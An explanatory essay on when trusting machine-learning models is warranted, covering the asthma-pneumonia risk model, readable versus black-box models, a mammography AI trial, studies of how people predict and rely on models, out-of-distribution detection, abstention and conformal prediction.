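Most people who use a model know neither its learned rule nor the procedure inside it, and researchers can rarely give them a tested account of either. Acting on the model's answers can still be reasonable if users have good evidence that it is reliable for the task and their inputs resemble those the evidence is based on.

### What makes trust warranted

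*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) starts from trust between people and defines trusting a model as believing it will meet a certain expectation and accepting the risk that it won't. The paper calls this expectation a contract and argues that a proper discussion of trust in a model must state the contract. For example, a loan officer expects a credit score to identify people who will default, while an applicant expects that nobody who deserves a loan will be refused one because of the score.

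A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, and trust in the model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its interface looks professional. This trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model were less accurate. It may still turn out well, since well-funded developers may produce both good interfaces and accurate models. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by changing the model's reliability and measuring how much people's trust changes. Trust should also be in proportion to reliability, because people misuse a model they trust too much and miss the benefits of one they trust too little.

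Average accuracy is not enough to decide how much to trust a model. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes/no task. If it is usually right about one recognisable group, someone who knows this can rely on it for that group. Current models more often have the reverse problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because it may fail on a question that looks much like one it answered correctly.

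Warranted trust can come from understanding how a model works, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, or from evidence of how it performs, which they call extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust requires a person to understand the model's real reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning. A layperson, for example, could follow every step of a small decision tree for diagnosing a disease and still not know whether the steps make medical sense. Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation, which may be a test, a record of past use or an expert's opinion.

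### A model that rated asthma as protective

In the 1990s, researchers compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced if-then rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

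The pattern was real. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explains that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner and that doctors, who consider them very high-risk, treat them aggressively and often admit them to intensive care. This lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have withheld the treatment that was keeping asthmatics alive.

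An ordinary test could not have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die when treated intensively and 20% would die at home, compared with 10% of other patients. The test data would confirm the 5%, because hospitals had treated those asthmatics intensively too. If doctors then relied on the model and sent asthmatics home, the correct prediction for the same patients would rise to 20%, so using the model would itself cause a concept shift.

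The neural network was trained on data from the same patients, so Caruana thinks it had probably learned the same pattern. The team considered the network too risky and chose logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each patient. They might have found a way to correct how the network handled asthma, but they couldn't know what other such patterns it contained. Caruana (2022) reports in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a later, readable model of pneumonia risk also rated a history of chest pain or heart disease as protective.

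Caruana adds that this model is right for a health insurer, which needs to know how patients fare under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. Whether a learned rule is acceptable therefore depends on what the model is used for.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, rather than use opaque models and explain them afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where.

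An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers without reflecting how the model reached them. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated its scores with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data. Race could therefore help a formula imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

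Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. A longer form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they enter 1% of the items wrongly, about 73% of 130-item forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. A judge who can read the rules can also see what they leave out. Rudin suspects many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

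In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the results and correcting the data helped much more.

This argument is strong for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and past arrests, and Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for such data. It is weaker for photographs and text, where neural networks have a large advantage, although Rudin thinks developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy. Readable rules also help catch errors only if someone can recognise a wrong rule. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous, but they might have mistaken a similar error about an obscure blood measurement for a discovery.

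### The case for tested performance

The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also relied on convincing theories of disease to choose treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing is a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation.

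Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a related argument about computer simulations in 2018, which they call computational reliabilism. A large simulation takes too many steps for anyone to check, so scientists cannot justify its results by following them. They can still be justified in believing the results if the process that produces them is usually right. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence for this:

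- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements
- agreement between different models of the same thing
- the record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

This argument applies less well to trained networks. A simulation's equations usually come from a theory that scientists have tested in many conditions, which gives them some reason to trust the simulation in new ones. A network's weights come only from its training data. Two networks whose predictions agree may also share a shortcut, as the five cyclone models did.

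Testing also takes a lot of data when failures are rare. If a model makes no errors on n independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of making none. After 300 cases without an error, the rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, all drawn from the distribution in which the model will be used.

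According to Jacovi and colleagues, an evaluation also needs correct labels, representative cases, and a measure of success that matches the contract, and the distribution must not change much afterwards. The pneumonia data fell short because they represented patients under normal care, which the planned use would have changed.

### What a mammography trial supports

A Swedish trial shows how strong the evidence for a model's performance can be. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. According to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one procedure or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software sent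 each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| The same for women with extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

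The figures for dense breasts come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026), and those for cancers found between screenings come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

Obtaining this evidence did not require knowing the rule the software had learned. The trial tested the whole procedure in use, including how the software affected what the radiologists did, whereas the pneumonia researchers tested predictions on records of past care. If the software had led the radiologists to miss many cancers, more women would have developed symptoms before their next screening.

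The evidence covers only women invited to routine screening in Sweden, usually every one and a half to two years. It is also limited to the software version and mammography machines in the trial, and to a procedure in which radiologists read the images. A clinic would need further evidence before using the software without radiologists, with another manufacturer's machines, or on women who come in because they have found a lump. Unfamiliar machines are a real concern, as D'Amour and colleagues found with eye images from a new type of camera.

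Whether it is reasonable to trust a model also depends on which outcome was measured. The trial is good evidence that screening with AI detects more cancers, but it does not yet show that fewer women die. Based on the table, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have gone undiagnosed until at least the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

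London's argument is persuasive here because a trial was possible and the planned use closely resembles it. A comparable trial for pneumonia would have meant sending some asthmatics home to see how many died. Caruana notes that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical. Understanding a model's rules is most valuable in cases like this, where nobody can safely observe the conditions that matter. It would also help after a change of machine or population, if it could show whether the model relies on something the change affects.

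### How people extrapolate from a model's answers

Most users can't read a model's rules and have no trial results to rely on, so they try the model on a few questions and guess where else it will work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate.

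For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly. When their estimates did change, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. Wrong answers tended to change people's estimates more often than correct ones. People were also too optimistic about some similar questions. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of players in a football team, they became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

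Users' guesses about what a model can do can lead them to get worse results from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that the second model can do all mathematics will give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers, while a user of the first will soon learn to give it only arithmetic.

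They then compared people's predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. The score is higher for confidence in correct answers and doubt about wrong ones, and the researchers varied how much more wrong answers count than right ones. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, a user should rely on the model only when at least 99% sure the answer is right.

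| Model | Score when users need to be 50% sure | Score when users need to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when the penalty for mistakes was low and the worst when it was very high. The reversal is small, however, and all eight scores in the last column lie between 0.379 and 0.392. At that penalty, the score mostly measures how much people doubted wrong answers, so they would have given wrong answers a better than 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that does not make the remaining mistakes easier to anticipate.

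*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond to a tool's record when money is at stake. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

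Trust therefore depended on the reliability people had seen, as warranted trust should. But the bids changed less than the error rates. Someone who expected the same error rates to continue and cared only about average earnings would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants had to write their own prompts, which may explain why the bids were low, but not why they were so close together.

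Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures make a tool harder to predict. The average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The lack of a significant difference is a potential problem with shortcuts, because their failures often have little to do with how difficult people find a task.

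People can sometimes predict a very complicated model well. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people political posts in the order that one of 25 algorithms had given them. The participants then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm met three conditions:

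- Available: people readily recognise the concept it uses.
- Compact: it uses one concept instead of a mixture of several.
- Aligned: it applies the concept as people would.

If any of these three conditions was missing, accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms as simple as counting certain words. Algorithms built on large language models were predictable if they met all three. So people can predict a model's behaviour without knowing its rule in detail if that behaviour matches an idea they already have. But a model that relies on a shortcut, as the skin-lesion classifier relied on rulers, may seem aligned only on familiar inputs.

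### Do people notice when a model is out of its depth?

People could catch many of a model's mistakes if they became suspicious of its predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 participants on each of three tasks. Two tasks were predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release, and the third was identifying someone's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases. For the defendants, the researchers could create a shift by training the model on older people and testing it on younger ones.

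| Task | Model, familiar | Model, shifted | People alone, familiar | People alone, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR data) | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Defendants (COMPAS data) | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Professions | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in every task. The gap was smaller on shifted cases, but people with help still did not significantly outperform the model. In the defendant tasks, the gap shrank mostly because the model got worse.

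Participants agreed with the model less often on out-of-distribution defendants, including when it was wrong, which is the right reaction. In the profession task, they agreed with it more often on out-of-distribution cases. Letting people change the inputs and see how the prediction changed made the model's help seem more useful but did not improve their decisions. This feature may have reinforced their biases, since participants who had it were more likely to name age and race as important.

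*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that participants in Chiang and Yin's 2021 experiment relied more on the model for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. They also thought they were worse at those cases themselves. Deferring to a model on a difficult case is sensible only if the case is not also difficult for the model.

People may fail to distinguish inputs inside the training data from inputs outside it. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes experiments in which participants adjusted an algorithm's numerical predictions. They should have made larger corrections for inputs outside the training data, but they made similar corrections for all inputs. Participants who saw both kinds of input were more than twice as far from the best prediction as those who saw only one kind. A warning on inputs outside the training data reduced this distance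 by 35%, and adding an endorsement of the other inputs increased the reduction to 49%. The messages helped even when inputs were only slightly outside the training range.

These experiments are limited evidence about professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, often with simulated AI. But AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) found that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse too. It also cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been 20% faster. A user's impression that a model helps is therefore weak evidence that it does.

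### Operating ranges and detectors

Since people often miss unfamiliar inputs, developers can try to identify those inputs for them. The simplest method is to state an operating range, the conditions the tests covered, such as patients' ages and scanner types. This takes little effort and developers should always do it, but a list of separate limits can miss unfamiliar combinations. For example, a bracket model's stated range of "strings of up to 40 brackets" includes `())(`, although the training data contained no string of that class.

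An automatic detector can account for combinations. One type flags an input if its activations are more than a set distance from those for the training data. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that such methods could accurately distinguish familiar from unfamiliar datasets of medical images, sound and movement. In its online study, people were less willing to act on a prediction with a low familiarity score.

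An out-of-distribution detector can only respond to something unusual in the input. A mole next to a ruler is familiar to the skin-lesion classifier, whichever clinic took the photograph. A pneumonia patient with asthma is also a familiar input, and the danger comes from a change in treatment that isn't in the patient's record. A new camera can also make every image look unusual without affecting the model's answers.

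### Referring unfamiliar inputs to a person

A model can also abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person. Developers often make a model abstain when its confidence is low, but this fails if the model's confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs, as AlphaFold3's did with altered proteins. A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs can trigger the referral instead.

Suppose a model is right on 98% of familiar inputs and 60% of shifted ones, and 10% of the inputs are shifted. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%. A detector catches 70% of the shifted inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. For every 1,000 inputs:

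| | Familiar | Shifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Referred to a person | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Answered by the model | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| Expected errors among these answers | 17.1 | 12 | 29.1 |

The detector refers 11.5% of inputs, and the model's accuracy on the rest is 1 − 29.1/885, or about 96.7%. Without the detector, the model would make 58 errors in 1,000 answers.

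This calculation assumes that, within both the shifted and the familiar group, the detector is equally likely to flag inputs the model gets wrong and inputs it gets right. If it flagged correct answers wherever possible, the model would be wrong on all 30 remaining shifted inputs and on 18 familiar ones, and accuracy would be only 94.6%. If it flagged errors first, the same number of referrals would remove every error. A developer therefore has to measure errors among the inputs the detector lets through, as well as how many shifted inputs it catches.

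The benefit also depends on how accurate the person is. The model would have been right on about 86 of the 115 referred inputs, or 75%. If the person is right 95% of the time, accuracy over all 1,000 inputs rises to 96.5%. If the person is right only 55% of the time, about as often as people were with the shifted defendants in Liu and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy falls to 91.9%, which is worse than letting the model answer everything.

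A study of fact-checking by Agarwal and Moehring (2025) supports this division of labour. The best policy they found was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People gave the prediction too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

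Developers can also learn from data how to combine human and machine judgements, but the resulting rule may not suit new conditions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted formulas that combine human and AI forecasts and tested them on topics left out of the fitting. Some formulas worked as well or better on the new topics, and others worked less well.

### Conformal prediction

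Another option is for a model to give a list of possible answers that is long enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, does this for any model, without using its rule. For a list that should miss the right answer at most a share α of the time, the steps are:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model has not trained on.
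2. Give each one a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, list every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.8, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A classifier that gives a mole a 70% chance of being harmless, a 25% chance of being melanoma and a 5% chance of being something else would list "harmless" and "melanoma", so a doctor would know that melanoma is still possible.

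The guarantee requires the 99 examples and the new input to be exchangeable, which means they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If the condition holds, the new input's score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the correct label is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model will produce long lists.

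The guarantee does not cover inputs from a new source, where people most need it, because those inputs are not exchangeable with the examples. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all inputs. If 10% of inputs are shifted, the lists could contain the right answer for 95% of familiar inputs and only 45% of shifted ones, and still average 90%. If shifted inputs later made up half of the total, the average would fall to 70%.

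In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by weighting each example by Q(x)/P(x), the same weighting developers can use in training. This restores the guarantee if the ratio is known, but again only for inputs that could occur in the original data. It therefore does not help with the disputed bracket strings.

### Monitoring after release

Conditions can change after even a good trial, so people who rely on a model also need to keep checking it. A detector can help before anyone knows which answers were right. The one in the worked example flags 70% of shifted inputs and 5% of familiar ones, so if s is the share of inputs that are shifted, the share it flags is

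f = 0.7s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.65s

If f rises from 11.5% to 18%, s has probably risen from 10% to 20%. The model's accuracy without referrals would then be about 90.4%. This estimate assumes that the new shifted inputs resemble the old ones. A different kind of shift might trigger the detector less often or reduce accuracy more.

Checking a sample of answers against the truth is more direct. With 400 random checks, a measured accuracy of 94% typically varies by about 1.2 percentage points by chance, so a fall to 90% would usually stand out. But only about 40 of those checks would be on shifted inputs, where measured accuracy would typically vary by nearly eight points. People who expect the model to do poorly on a particular group of inputs therefore need to check more of them than a random sample would provide.

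A model that affects what people do also affects which of its mistakes they can later discover. If a hospital sends a pneumonia patient home because the model predicted low risk, and the patient dies, the hospital can learn that the prediction was wrong. But when it admits a patient who would have recovered at home, it sees only that the patient recovered. The hospital should therefore work out which outcomes it will be able to check before it starts using the model.
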